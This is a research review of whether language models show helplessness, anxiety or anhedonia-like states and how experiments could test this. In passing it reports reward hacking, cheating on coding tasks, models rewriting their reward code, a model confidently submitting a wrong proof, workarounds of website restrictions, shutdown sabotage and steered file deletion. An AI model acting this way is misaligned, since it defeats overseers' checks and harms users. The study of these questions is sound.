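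Thrashing can also have causes other than wrong rewards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, describes thrashing over other things, such as variable names in code. Anthropic now thinks that memorised sequences in general can cause it. The behaviour appeared in roughly 0.01% of training transcripts, about 70% less often than in Opus 4.6. The model usually recovered, but sometimes gave up and submitted an empty answer.

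Thrashing can also start without a memorised answer. While developing Mythos 5, Anthropic tried safeguards that altered the model's abilities as it ran. Early versions of these safeguards made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly, and it showed similar distress. In each case, something keeps the model from producing what its reasoning calls for.

Answer thrashing is the closest known case of a reward history producing a loop. The evidence would be stronger if someone trained two copies of a model on the same problems, gave one of them a few wrong answer keys, and compared how often each copy thrashed. The known cases also seem confined to particular answers or phrases, whereas helplessness spreads to other tasks. A model that thrashes over one triangle problem has not given up on geometry in general. Nor does the thrashing reduce its reward during training, because 48 was the rewarded answer.

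### Emotion patterns during failure

Models in these loops often write as if they were upset, and their internal activity changes too. Anthropic averaged Mythos Preview's internal activity over 40 cases of thrashing. Patterns associated with words such as "stubborn" and "outraged" rose when the model first wrote the wrong answer, stayed high while it thrashed, and returned to normal when it recovered. Patterns associated with "calm" and "content" moved in the opposite direction.

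Similar changes accompany ordinary failure. In one case, Mythos Preview was trying to prove an inequality that was unprovable as stated. The pattern for "desperate" rose as its attempts failed and dropped when the model settled for a trivial special case, with some of the variables set to zero. The model then went over this approach 56 times, and the pattern rose again when it briefly doubted the approach. It finally presented an incorrect proof with confidence.

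In another case, a tool that Mythos Preview needed returned no output, and the model tried 847 times to get around the problem. "Frustrated" peaked early, "desperate" built up gradually, and "sorry" rose as the model drafted its apology. This was persistence more than a loop, because the model kept inventing new workarounds, such as hiding output in file names. It was also far from helplessness, since the model kept trying long after a person would probably have reported the fault.

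In some cases, these patterns might only reflect emotional words in the text. When the tool was broken, for example, the model wrote in its code that the situation was getting desperate. But in Opus 4.6, a pattern linked to frustration was active when work on an integral kept leading back to where it had started, even though the model called this "amazing". Another pattern, linked to panic and anxiety, was active during thrashing but also during many long stretches of reasoning that expressed no distress, so it is a poor sign of distress by itself.

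In a blackmail test, Sofroniew and colleagues showed that changing such a pattern can change what a model does. Shah recounts that they also connected desperation, or a lack of calm, with *reward hacking*, which means earning a reward by exploiting a flaw in a task instead of doing the task. Anthropic sometimes saw the "desperate" pattern rise in Mythos Preview before this kind of behaviour. None of this shows that desperation keeps a loop going. To test that, researchers could weaken the pattern during a loop and see whether the model stops sooner.

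### Copying, character or reward?

Copying is the best explanation for repeated commands. Most of the repetition remains even when the model isn't told that it failed, so the explanation doesn't require a despairing character or a memory of past rewards. Copying explains less about Gemma's spirals. A conversation that begins calmly contains no frustration to copy, so something else must produce the first frustrated reply. After that, copying can make each reply more extreme than the last.

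A character learned from human text would explain the form of the spirals. Gemma's most frustrated replies often mention taking a deep breath, which a program cannot do. Base models also continue emotional openings with some frustration, even though they have had no reward training. But all the companies' models learn from large amounts of human writing, and only Gemma and Gemini spiralled in these tests. So even if the character comes from human text, post-training seems to determine whether rejection brings it out.

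That leaves open whether rewards or some other part of post-training was responsible. In answer thrashing, researchers knew that a reward had pushed the model towards a particular wrong answer, and they found signs of that answer inside the model. Nobody has comparable evidence for Gemma. Even if rewards did shape Gemma's reactions, they might have done so by favouring apologetic replies rather than through a long history of failure that made the model despair.

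An experiment could distinguish these two routes. Researchers could give several copies of one base model the same worked examples. They could then reward some copies for contrite replies, train others mainly on tasks they cannot solve, and train the rest on tasks they can solve. If only the copies rewarded for contrition spiralled when users rejected their answers, Gemma's behaviour would look like a learned manner of speaking. If the copies with a history of failure also spiralled, the comparison with depression would be much stronger. The rewards on unsolvable tasks would have to vary, because the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all receive the same reward.

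## How can an agent be tested for these states?

A test for helplessness has to distinguish an agent that has given up from one that has sensibly stopped. Every failure is evidence that a task may be too hard, and another attempt usually uses time or other resources, so a good agent stops at some point. Experimenters first have to work out where that point is.

### When stopping is right

Suppose a task is worth 1 point, each attempt costs 0.05, and the agent may stop at any time. Every attempt has the same chance of success, but the agent doesn't know what it is. Another attempt is worth making while the agent's estimate of that chance is above 0.05. If the agent starts with a uniform belief, meaning that it considers every chance from 0 to 1 equally likely, its estimate after n failures is

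1 / (n + 2)

The estimate is 1/3 after one failure, 1/19 after 17 and 1/20 after 18, so the agent should stop after about 18 failures. It doesn't need to plan further ahead, because another failure could only lower the estimate and a success would end the task.

A second agent has often failed at other tasks and carries that history over. It starts with a Beta(1,9) belief, which is the uniform belief plus eight failures. Its estimated chance of success starts at 1/10 and falls to 1/20 after 10 failures on the new task, so it stops there.

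The second agent's earlier stop is a fault only if the old tasks are unrelated to the new one. If the tasks are similar, the second agent is using evidence that the first one lacks. If the new task is impossible, the second agent loses 0.5 points, while the first loses 0.9.

Even an unjustified early stop can be hard to detect. Over tasks whose chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the second agent earns an average of 0.76 points per task and the first earns 0.77, because most successes come within ten attempts. But on tasks where each attempt has a one in ten chance of success, the second agent solves 65% and the first solves 85%. A test therefore needs tasks that are hard but still worth continuing, and the experimenter has to know what the agent could have learned about them from its history.

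Agents can also be too persistent. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, in most cases by working around a restriction when it should have stopped. A test that counted every extra attempt as healthy would give such an agent a good score.

### Seven tests and their comparisons

Each of these tests adapts an experiment on people or animals, and each compares the agent with a copy that has a different history.

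| Test | What the agent faces | Main measure | Comparison copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escape after yoked training | A new task in which acting works | Attempts, and further attempts after the first success | A twin that controlled the same outcomes, and a copy with neither history |
| Slot machines | Known machines and an untried one | How readily it tries the new one, and whether it returns after a high payment | A copy that first played machines with the same average payment but steady results |
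| Effort for reward | An easy task with low pay or a hard one with high pay | Share of hard tasks accepted at each level of pay and effort | A copy without the history that is equally good at the hard task |
| Approach-avoidance conflict | A better goal near a threat or a worse goal that is safe | Choice of the better goal, and overall success | An unpunished copy with the same information about threats |
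| Reversal | A learned rule that changes to its opposite | Errors after the change, and needless switches before it | A copy without the history that learned the first rule equally well |
| Persistence after rejection | Several rejected answers, then a task it can solve | New attempts, and success on the solvable task | A copy that received neutral replies |
| Speed of learning | Further training on a new task | Improvement from the copy's own starting point | A yoked twin, and a copy without reward training |

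### Escape after yoked training

The original test for helplessness is Seligman and Maier's experiment with dogs. Schulz has adapted its first half to language models, but his model copies could learn what an answer earned without trying it. A closer version of the second half, the shuttle box test, would give each copy a new task in which an action with a small penalty brings a reward, and let it learn only from the actions it takes.

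The experimenter would then count attempts before and after the first success. A copy that rarely tries at first but keeps trying after a success has low expectations that it can still correct. A copy that succeeds and then stops trying again behaves more like the yoked dogs that occasionally jumped the barrier but learned little from it.

A leftover habit could look like helplessness in this test. Schulz's yoked copies might avoid the useful action in the new task just because it resembled the answer that had lost them points. Schulz guarded against a similar problem by running every test twice, with the meanings of the two answers swapped the second time.

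The test can also mislead if the yoked agent loses its choice of actions as well as its control over outcomes. Schulz describes an experiment by Ostrovski and colleagues in which a passive agent trained on exactly the data that an active agent had generated. The active agent learned the task, but the passive one did not. The design follows an older experiment in which one kitten walked through an environment and another rode along. A yoked agent that doesn't choose its own actions might later fail only because it never learned from its own mistakes. To avoid this, either both agents should choose their own actions or both should follow the same script.

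### What the slot machines showed in people

Huys and colleagues turned their Bayesian model of control into a game. People imagined a casino with 100 rooms and made eight choices in each. A room began with a single slot machine, and a new one appeared whenever the player had tried every machine on the screen, so there was nearly always an untried machine. Rewards ranged from 0 to 9 points. In the first 50 rooms the rewards were very erratic, to mirror the yoked animals' lack of control, and in the other 50 they were fairly reliable.

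Weak belief in control and weak interest in rewards can lead to similar choices in this game, so the same people also made 300 choices between two stacks of cards whose chances of reward slowly drifted. Belief in control does not affect the best strategy with the cards, so this task gave a separate estimate of β, the effective size of rewards.

The participants were 15 patients in a current episode of major depression and 17 healthy people. The patients were more likely than the healthy people to stay with a machine that had paid badly and to leave one that had paid well. People who scored higher on a hopelessness questionnaire played as if they believed they had less control, especially in the reliable rooms that followed the erratic ones. People with more symptoms of anhedonia had a lower β but did not learn more slowly.

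Huys and colleagues then plotted each person using only the two numbers fitted to their choices, belief in control and β. A straight line through the graph classified 83% of people correctly. It correctly identified 69% of patients (its sensitivity) and 94% of healthy people (its specificity).

These percentages come from very few people. The 69% sensitivity doesn't match any whole number of patients out of 15, but it does match 9 of 13. Combined with 16 of 17 healthy people, that also gives the overall accuracy of 83%, so the calculation may have left out two patients. With 13 patients, one person changes the sensitivity by about 8 percentage points, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 90%. Calling everybody healthy would have given an accuracy of 57%, compared with the 83% reported.

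Huys and colleagues don't report testing the dividing line on new people, and a line fitted to one group usually does worse on the next. They also didn't compare depressed patients with patients who had other disorders, so the pattern might not be specific to depression. If one person in ten in some population were depressed, more than 40% of the people flagged by a test with these rates would not be depressed. The experiment shows that choices in a game can reflect hopelessness and anhedonia, but it doesn't give a cutoff that anyone could use for diagnosis, and a cutoff for people would not transfer to machines.

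It also doesn't test whether helplessness is *learned*. Everyone played the erratic rooms first, so nobody knows whether those rooms lowered anyone's belief in control. Huys and colleagues say they still need to test the opposite order. This is easy with an artificial agent, because one copy can start in erratic rooms and another in reliable rooms with the same average reward. Both copies then play identical rooms, and any consistent difference between them must come from the first half.

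Two features of artificial agents could produce a misleading result. A simple learner that stores a separate average for each machine has no general belief to carry from room to room, so it will show no effect whatever its history. In a language model, the temperature setting works like β. Halving the temperature makes choices as consistent as doubling every reward would, so an experimenter who changed it between copies might mistake the effect for anhedonia. One advantage over testing patients is that the experimenter can read the probability of each choice directly from the model.

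### Unable or unwilling?

An agent that turns down a hard task may have lost the ability to do it or the willingness to try. This is Schulz and Scheuber's distinction between an ability and a disposition. An experimenter can test which was lost by first requiring every copy of the agent to do the task, then letting the copies choose whether to do it.

Suppose success on the hard task gives 3 points and each attempt subtracts 1 point for effort, while the easy task always gives 1 point and takes no effort. A copy of the agent that solves the hard task 80% of the time earns an average of 3 × 0.8 − 1 = 1.4 points, so it should choose the hard task. If another copy has become worse at the hard task and succeeds only 60% of the time, it averages 0.8 points and should choose the easy one. Choosing the hard task less often is therefore a sign of reduced willingness only if the copy still performs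 as well as before when the hard task is the only option.

In the human version, people repeatedly choose between easy work for a small reward and hard work for a larger one. In a study by Kuhn and colleagues, reported by Neuroscience News, 40 people who had recovered from depression chose the hard task less often than 68 people in a healthy comparison group. The difference shrank when the researchers accounted for anhedonia.

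People may refuse effort for several reasons, and a simple model separates them:

chance of accepting = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + sR − kE)))

R is the reward and E the effort. The numbers s and k set how much the agent responds to each, and b is its readiness to accept effort in general. Take an ordinary copy with b = 0 and s = k = 1, a reluctant copy with b lowered to −2, and an anhedonic copy with s lowered to 0.5:

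| Offer | Ordinary copy accepts | Reluctant copy accepts | Anhedonic copy accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points for 1 unit of effort | 95% | 73% | 73% |
| 8 points for 5 units of effort | 95% | 73% | 27% |

Only the second offer separates the reluctant copy from the anhedonic one. *A computational approach to understanding effort based decision making in depression* attributes the lower willingness of people with depression to work for rewards mainly to a change like the one in b, with normal sensitivity to reward and effort. If so, some of what looks like anhedonia in this kind of test comes from that change rather than from reduced sensitivity to reward.

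Research on anhedonia is mixed overall. Robinson and Chase (2017), in *Learning and Choice in Mood Disorders*, found that depressed people generally learn which actions bring reward about as well as other people do, and rate sweet tastes as about equally pleasant. People's reports of anhedonia can also vary independently of their behaviour in tests.

Language models' reports about themselves can also fail to match their behaviour. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) gave a small Mistral model tasks with different kinds of encouragement and had it rate its motivation beforehand. Wording meant to induce guilt raised its average rating from 81.0 to 89.8, but its performance score stayed at 5.1. The promise of money also raised the rating, to 85.0, while performance fell slightly. Demotivating wording lowered effort and performance, but an instruction that discourages work tests obedience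 at least as much as motivation.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested whether models produce better work for prizes they have said they prefer. In imaginary competitions, a sponsor would fund some intervention if a model's translation or incident report won. The researchers found a gap between stated preferences and effort. Such a result is convincing only if the task leaves room for better work. To check this, the researchers kept the prize the same, a healthcare intervention at a children's hospital, and urged the model to make its greatest effort.

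The clearest sign of a change in willingness would be that a model can still do everything it could before but chooses differently. Honarmand, Mahdipour Aghabagher and Schrimpf (2026), in *Reward valuation in large language models*, produced anhedonia-like choices by intervening inside language models. Schulz and Scheuber class the result as a changed disposition because the models kept their skills. This distinguishes anhedonia from general damage, which would also have made the models worse at tasks they had to do. But the intervention created the state directly, so the result doesn't show that disappointing rewards would.

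Researchers can also use an intervention to test a suspected cause. If lowering some internal signal makes a model refuse hard tasks that it can do, they can look for the same lowered signal in a model with a long history of failure. *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning* (2026) instead trained models on examples of unhealthy choices. The models became more passive, hopeless and anhedonic in their writing and in their answers to a depression questionnaire. Because the examples themselves showed this kind of behaviour, the result is little evidence about whether failure could cause it.

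### Threats and promised relief

In an approach-avoidance conflict, an animal or a person can reach something good only by facing something unpleasant. Prasad's grid gives simulated agents this conflict by placing a valuable goal behind lava. The agent can also finish the task by a safe route, so one that avoids the lava but keeps finishing is cautious. An agent that doesn't finish by either route may simply be incompetent.

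Another of Prasad's grids was a narrow corridor past lava. It could not reveal caution, because every agent had to pass the lava at about the same distance. An experimenter should therefore first check that ordinary agents sometimes take each route.

An agent can also pass a test for one disorder because it has another. When Prasad gave agents both the penalty for nearby threats and a high penalty for stepping forward, they stopped moving, so the test could no longer detect their avoidance. Agents trained to seek threats died in the lava in 70% to 82% of episodes, but none died once Prasad also made them strongly prefer immediate rewards, because they would not take the several committed steps needed to reach the lava.

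A good set of tests should also show which fault is present. In Prasad's three-dimensional world, the penalty on movement reduced steps forward without making agents visit a tile that gave a drug-like bonus. The bonus kept agents on that tile 63% to 78% of the time without reducing their steps forward.

*The Pain Axis* (2026) tested three Qwen2.5 language models by making them choose between relief and avoiding harm. The researchers steered the models by adding a fixed pattern associated with pain to their internal activity. Pressing a button would end the steering but also cause harm, such as deleting somebody's files. The researchers compared the results with those from an unsteered model and from a button that only promised relief.

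*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) repeated the test and found that the model's choices depended heavily on the order of the options. In one setup, the steered model deleted the files in 67.3% of trials when the prompt described the relief button first, but in 9.4% when the button came second. With a sham intervention in place of the pain pattern, the model never deleted the files in either order. The steering changed the model's choices, but much of the change was a greater tendency to pick the first option.

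Other results also fit poorly with a search for relief. In the original data, the steered model pressed a harmless relief button in 55.7% of trials, compared with 86.4% under the sham, although a model that wanted relief should have pressed it more. A pattern for sadness led to harmful choices about as often as the one for pain when the alternative was a switch connected to nothing. (The two did differ sharply in later tests, where the alternative was to turn on a desk lamp.)

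Williams proposes a version without the promises. The model would get several unlabelled buttons, each of which changes its internal state differently, and would have to learn what they do by pressing them. If the states work as pleasant and unpleasant ones do, the model should favour buttons that improve its state, and favour them more strongly when it starts from a bad one. Williams would also stop the model from writing between presses, or insert the same dummy text each time. Otherwise the model could base its choices on gloomy sentences it had written rather than on the state itself.

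### When the rule changes

In a reversal learning task, one of two options usually brings a reward, until the two switch roles without warning. Robinson and Chase report that depressed people do worse on tasks like this, where the rules change, even though their basic learning is mostly intact. They suggest that some patients may be using a different strategy, such as switching after every loss, rather than learning more slowly.

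Suppose the better option gives 1 point 80% of the time and the worse one 20% of the time. An agent that stays after each win and switches after each loss chooses the better option 80% of the time and averages 0.68 points per turn, while an agent that always chose it would average 0.80. But the switching agent adapts to a reversal almost at once, because it changes after a single loss. If the experimenter counted only errors after the reversal, this agent would look healthier than one that had learned the rule properly. Counting needless switches before the reversal distinguishes the two.

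The reversed rule also has to be new to every copy. Schulz's copies had all kept practising the reversed answer, so the small advantage that the copies with control had on that target (0.61 percentage points, with an interval from −0.52 to 1.82) is weak evidence about their flexibility.

A related test, outcome devaluation, is better suited to loops. The experimenter keeps the rule the same but makes the reward worthless. An action chosen for the reward should stop, while a habit may continue. Schulz and Scheuber describe an experiment by Gillan and colleagues in which patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder learned to earn rewards as well as healthy people did. After the researchers announced that some of the rewards were worthless, the patients kept responding for them more often than the healthy people did.

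An experimenter could set one of an artificial agent's rewards to zero in a separate phase and then watch the agent without giving it feedback, so that it learns nothing from the test. Continued responding would not prove that the agent is stuck in a habit, because an agent that has lost track of which response earns which reward cannot tell which action has become pointless. Gillan's patients also knew less about which response earned which reward, so the experimenter needs a separate test of what the agent knows.

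### Persistence after rejection

Hiroto and Seligman gave people insoluble problems and then a noise they could escape. Most of the rejection experiments with chatbots include only the first stage, repeated failure, so they measure how a model behaves while it is failing at something it may be right to abandon. A test for helplessness should then give the model a problem it could solve in a fresh conversation, and count both its new attempts and its successes.

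The comparison copy would work through the same problems and receive neutral replies. If the rejected copy then failed more often in the same conversation, its history would have affected it only through the conversation's text. To test for a lasting state, researchers would have to train one copy on a record of failures and start both copies in new conversations.

Counting attempts alone would be misleading, because a model that sends the same faulty command ten times is not persisting in any useful sense. Quitting is also ambiguous. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* reports that models try to end bad experiences when they can. A model that leaves an abusive conversation but works normally in the next one has not become helpless.

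A test should also count honest attempts separately from shortcuts, because a model that has abandoned honest work can still appear active. *Breaking Bad* (2026) gave models coding tasks that they could not honestly complete, and strengthened or weakened an internal pattern associated with a task going badly. On one task, the model cheated in 97% of attempts without steering and in none when the pattern was weakened. On another, strengthening the pattern raised cheating from 41% to 87%.

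The same experiment illustrates the difference between ability and willingness. Moderate steering changed how long the model kept trying honest fixes, but its scores on general tests stayed stable, so it had not become a worse programmer. At one moderate setting, the model also wrote more about frustration and failure, but the change in honest attempts is better evidence because it doesn't depend on how the model describes itself.

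### Speed of learning

The last test in the table measures how quickly a copy learns from further training. The nearest animal counterpart is the dogs' slow progress in the shuttle box. The experimenter has to measure performance repeatedly during training, as Schulz did.

In his experiment, testing the copies only at the end would have shown no difference between them. Testing them only at the start would have been misleading for two of the four targets, because the copies that later learned faster began behind the others.

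An agent may learn slowly because it has lost plasticity rather than because it is helpless. Lost plasticity slows learning even when the agent is given the answers, so if a copy learns normally from supplied answers but slowly by trial and error, the problem is more likely to lie in what it chooses to try. Testing the same copies both ways would come closer to distinguishing lost plasticity from helplessness than any of Schulz's tests did.

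## When does a test show more than imitation of human text?

Language models are trained on a lot of writing about anxious and hopeless people, so an anxious or hopeless answer may be imitation. Comparing a model that was given a frightening story with a copy that wasn't does not rule this out, because their answers may differ only because the first model is continuing the story as a human writer would.

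### A questionnaire for GPT-4

In *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models*, Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 a clinical questionnaire that measures how anxious a person feels at the moment. The person rates 20 statements, such as "I am tense", from 1 to 4, so totals run from 20 to 80. In people, a total of up to 37 indicates little or no anxiety, and 45 or more indicates high anxiety.

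GPT-4 answered the questionnaire under three conditions: without any added text, after a first-person account of a traumatic event, and after such an account followed by a relaxation exercise. The researchers used five accounts and five exercises, each about 300 words long.

| What GPT-4 read first | Average score | Lowest and highest averages |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30.8 | – |
| A traumatic account | 67.8 | 61.6 (car accident) to 77.2 (military) |
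| An account, then a relaxation exercise | 44.4 | 35.6 (exercise drafted for chatbots) to 54.0 (winter scene) |

Neutral texts raised the score less than the traumatic accounts did, and lowered it less than the exercises did.

GPT-4 received each statement in a separate request that included the whole story. Each total therefore adds up scores from twenty fresh conversations, so no mood could build up from one answer to the next. Ben-Zion and colleagues say they use "state anxiety" as a metaphor for the model's answers, but they also conclude that GPT-4 "is negatively affected by emotional text".

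TU Dresden's *Advancing research on the human mind* (2026) describes experiments in which Wekenborg and colleagues extended the method to six models and seven states, including sadness, worry and stress. The models rated each state on a scale, and a breathing exercise given as text lowered the ratings. After a text meant to induce sadness, a model also completed sentences more negatively, a bias known from depression research. An outside expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A study shows that some AI models can simulate emotions* (2026) noted that the researchers had measured this bias in only one model, and that ratings of sadness, anger and disgust stayed above their starting levels after the exercise.

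Wekenborg and colleagues propose using language models to study mental disorders and to try out psychological treatments before testing them on people.

### One score, two explanations

Schulz and Scheuber point out that the text used to train language models includes clinical textbooks, questionnaires and first-person reports of trauma. If a narrator describes an ambush and then rates the statement "I am tense", a model that is good at predicting text will predict a high rating, or a lower one if a relaxation exercise comes in between. The model doesn't need anything resembling anxiety to make either prediction.

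Ben-Zion and colleagues tried reworded questions in case GPT-4 had memorised answers to the originals. Models may well have learned such tests. In *GPT-4 shows potential for identifying social anxiety from clinical interview data*, GPT-4 answered yes when asked whether it was familiar with a published social anxiety questionnaire and its scoring. But rewording does not solve the larger problem, because a model that has learned how frightened people talk can answer questions that were not in its training data.

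In an interview for Nautilus' *Does Your Chatbot Need a Therapist?* (2026), Wekenborg accepted that the models might recognise the study design and give the expected answers, but replied that the output changes either way. For some purposes, a change in output is enough. If a stressed doctor's messages make a medical chatbot give worse advice, the hospital has a problem whatever the cause. But using a model to study a disorder makes sense only if the model shares something with patients beyond their answers.

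The relaxation results are open to the same doubt. Schulz and Scheuber note that in Wekenborg and colleagues' data, the mindfulness text cut the ratings by more than half even when nobody had induced a state in the models. A falling score is therefore poor evidence that a treatment relieved something. It doesn't prove imitation either, because a calm person might also report less stress after a breathing exercise.

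### Three things to establish

Schulz and Scheuber divide the claim that a machine's state corresponds to a human psychiatric process into three parts, with a criterion for each.

The first criterion is that the machine's history caused a change. To meet it, a study must compare the machine with an identical copy that lacks the history, show whether an ability or a disposition changed, and record whether the change survives a new conversation. The anxiety study meets this criterion only partly. It compares GPT-4 with and without the story, but a questionnaire score doesn't show whether an ability or a disposition changed.

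The second criterion is that only a process shared with people explains the change. It follows how neuropsychologists check a low score on a memory test, which could come from memory loss, poor concentration or faking. One check is a recognition test with two options per question. Someone who remembers nothing and guesses will get about 25 of 50 questions right, so a person who gets only 10 right probably recognised the correct answers and avoided them.

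Imitation is the most important alternative explanation for a language model's behaviour, but the model may also be playing a character, reacting to the order of the answer options, or showing the effects of general damage from its training. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe how overlooking such explanations has misled research on deception, self-preservation and other human-like failures in AI. In one case, researchers reported that models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism, apparently to preserve themselves. Later investigators traced much of the behaviour to ambiguous instructions and an incentive to finish the task.

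Gupta and colleagues also tested how much a result can depend on the model that scores it. They rescored one set of answers, from models that narrow training was supposed to have made broadly harmful, using different judges and cutoffs. The share rated harmful ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also trained a model on unpopular but harmless tastes in art and design, and the judge still rated 5.88% of its coherent answers as harmful. Experiments that train a model to be hopeless or frustrated need a similar comparison with a copy trained on odd but emotionally neutral material.

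Gupta and colleagues accept describing models in human terms if the evidence fits the claim. They ask for less evidence for a statement about what a model does than for one about the mechanism behind it.

Ruling out other explanations still doesn't show which human process the machine shares. The third criterion is therefore that the results fit one theory of the process better than its rivals, as when silencing part of the rats' cortex separated the two theories of helplessness. Schulz and Scheuber work through the case of the patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder who kept responding for worthless rewards. One theory attributes this to a weak grasp of what each action achieves, the other to habits that repetition has made too strong. The theories predict different results in an artificial agent that shows the same behaviour:

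| Test | Weak grasp of outcomes | Excessive habit |
|---|---|---|
| Compare short and long training | The behaviour appears after both | It appears only after long training |
| Check what the agent knows | It knows less about which action earns which reward | Its knowledge is intact |
| Silence the pathway from cue to action | It keeps working for worthless rewards | It stops |

The last test is the most informative for a language model. In the first two rows, a model that has read about habits might produce the pattern its reading suggests, but silencing a pathway changes the network without changing what the model has read. However, experimenters must first find separate pathways for goals and habits, which are usually entangled in current networks.

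### Forecasts and told copies

Schulz and Scheuber propose two checks for imitation. The first is a forecast, for experiments that use a text to induce the state. The experimenters show the text to models that took no part in the experiment and ask them to predict the score of a person who has read it and, separately, the score of a language model that has read it. They repeat the question in several wordings and decide beforehand how close a prediction must be to count as a match.

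The forecasting models have to come from other developers. If a copy of GPT-4 correctly predicted GPT-4's score, it might just be answering the same question in another form. A model from another company was trained on the same published literature but otherwise has little in common with GPT-4.

For the anxiety study, the forecasters were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. All three predicted that a person's score would rise after the traumatic accounts and fall after the relaxation exercises. They also predicted the size of both changes, but did not reproduce the score for each text. Each model's outputs stated that it was unfamiliar with the study, but a model's training data can include text about a study that the model cannot recall.

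Given the forecasts, the experiment cannot distinguish an anxiety-like state from a continuation of the story. GPT-4 could still have such a state, because a model with the same process as people would give the same scores.

Schulz and Scheuber also repeated the experiment on the three forecasters and GPT-4o, and the rise and fall appeared in all four. Two results did not match the forecasts. The original researchers had seen the score fall after a neutral text, a vacuum cleaner manual, but the new runs did not reproduce this. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell further after relaxation than any forecaster had predicted, and kept doing so when the test was repeated. This larger fall is a reason to look inside the model for the cause, but it is not evidence that the model had been anxious, because forecasters make mistakes.

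A forecast does not work for a state that training has put into the weights, because the conversation contains no text about the training for another model to read. Such a state can instead be tested with a told copy, which is a copy of the model without that training that receives the training history as text. The anxiety study does not need a told copy, because nobody trained GPT-4 on the stories. *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning* could use one, because it trained models on examples of depressed choices. The told copy would be the original model with those examples in its prompt. If it wrote as hopelessly as the trained model, the trained model's writing would show no more than reading a description can produce.

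If a copy of the model that only read a description of the training did not change, the training would have added something, provided the copy can use such a description. A small model might ignore a long training history in its prompt, so experimenters should first check that it can use one on a different task. Reading and training may also affect a model differently even when the content is the same.

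Comparison with a told copy also cannot rule out the possibility that rewards have strengthened a character the model imitates. Schulz and Scheuber cite an experiment in which researchers rewarded a model for giving incorrect advice. In its written reasoning, the model began to refer more often to DAN, a persona that users had invented to get chatbots to drop their safety rules. To test for such a character, experimenters would have to remove the internal feature associated with it and see whether the behaviour remains.

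### An audit of 43 studies

Schulz and Scheuber then rated 43 studies that had applied psychiatric terms to a machine or induced a comparable state in one:

| Criterion | Met | Partly met | Not tested | Contradicted by the study's own data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The history caused the change | 11 | 25 | 7 | – |
| Only a shared process explains it | 0 | 15 | 14 | 13 |
| One theory fits better than its rivals | 0 | 8 | 35 | – |

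(The second criterion did not apply to one study.)

No study of a text-trained model used a test that ruled out imitation, because none compared the model with a forecast of its behavior or with a copy that was only told what had happened. In 12 of the 13 contradicted studies, a description, an instruction or a change in the content of the input reproduced at least part of the effect. Imitation could not explain the effects in nine studies, either because the agents had never learned from text or because the experimenters altered the network and kept the input the same in every condition.

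Only three studies tested a named psychiatric theory against rival theories, and none was conclusive. One compared two theories of disorganised speech in psychosis, and its results matched neither. Chalmers and colleagues counted the depression-like signs that each change to their agents produced, but did not work out in advance what each theory predicted. The third, Schulz's experiment with yoked language models, had no told copy.

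The audit also shows that good evidence is scarce because studies that use psychiatric theories and questionnaires mostly induce states by describing them, while studies in which the state comes from an agent's own experience seldom test a psychiatric theory. Only two of the language-model studies, one by Schulz and one by Denison and colleagues, relied on consequences alone. Denison and colleagues rewarded models on a series of tasks that the models could exploit without doing the work. The models later rewrote a mock-up of the code that calculated their reward, rarely but often enough to measure.

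These ratings are provisional. Claude Opus 5.5 made them under rules that Schulz and Scheuber wrote, and GPT-6 Astra then rated the same studies independently. The two models agreed on the overall class of 41 studies, but less often on the second criterion. No human checked the ratings, and both models could have misread a study in the same way. Schulz and Scheuber also included Schulz's own preprint, though it got at most a partial pass on the third criterion. Their search probably missed relevant machine-learning studies because these rarely use psychiatric terms.

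A more basic weakness of the forecasting rule is that it gives less weight to effects that psychiatry has documented well, because other models can predict them more easily. The rule may therefore discard real similarities along with imitations, and nobody has measured how often this happens. Schulz and Scheuber accept this because they consider a false claim about a human disorder a worse error than missing a real similarity.

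### Chatbots at a slot machine

One study in the audit falls between imitation and experience. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) gave six language models $100 each to play a slot machine. Each bet had a 30% chance of paying back three times its size, so it lost 10% on average, and the best choice was to stop at once. The models went bankrupt in at most 3.1% of games when every bet was fixed at $10, but in 5.4% to 72.3% of games, depending on the model, when they could choose any bet from $5 to $100.

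The models lost money through their own bets, so their later choices responded to consequences. But the prompt told them they were in a casino, and half of its versions suggested there might be a hidden pattern. Schulz and Scheuber object that this suggestion describes the belief under study, and that the reasoning scored as an illusion of control was most prominent in the versions that included it.

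Lee and colleagues answer part of the objection. Instructions to set a target or maximise the reward led to more bankruptcies than the hint about patterns did. When Lee and colleagues left out the prompts containing the hint, models that could choose their bets still wrote more about patterns in four of six cases, and less in the other two. But the wording of the prompt made a large difference, as the bankruptcy rate across four models that could choose their bets was 11.5% with no added instructions and 59.0% with all five.

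The clearest result comes from an experiment with Llama 3.1 8B that changed one part of the betting rule at a time:

| Betting rule | Went bankrupt | Bet again after a first loss | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $70 every round | 2% | 18% | 1.0 |
| Model picks one bet, up to $70, and keeps it | 5% | 45% | 1.9 |
| Model picks a new bet each round, up to $70 | 85% | 100% | 15.9 |
| Model picks a new bet each round, up to $100 | 80% | 100% | 15.1 |

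Lee and colleagues conclude that bankruptcy rises because the model can choose a new bet after a loss, which is when a gambler would chase losses. A simpler explanation is that adjustable bets let the model play longer. After losing a fixed $70 bet, the model has $30 left and must stake all of it or stop. If it can lower its bet, it can afford to keep playing, and anyone who plays a losing machine for long enough will probably go broke.

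Their measure of loss chasing doesn't settle this. After a single loss, bets as a share of the remaining money rose by 58% when models could choose how much to bet, compared with 10% when bets were fixed. But if a model bet $30 out of $100, lost and bet $30 again, the share would rise by 43% even though the bet stayed the same. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the measure as exposure to risk.

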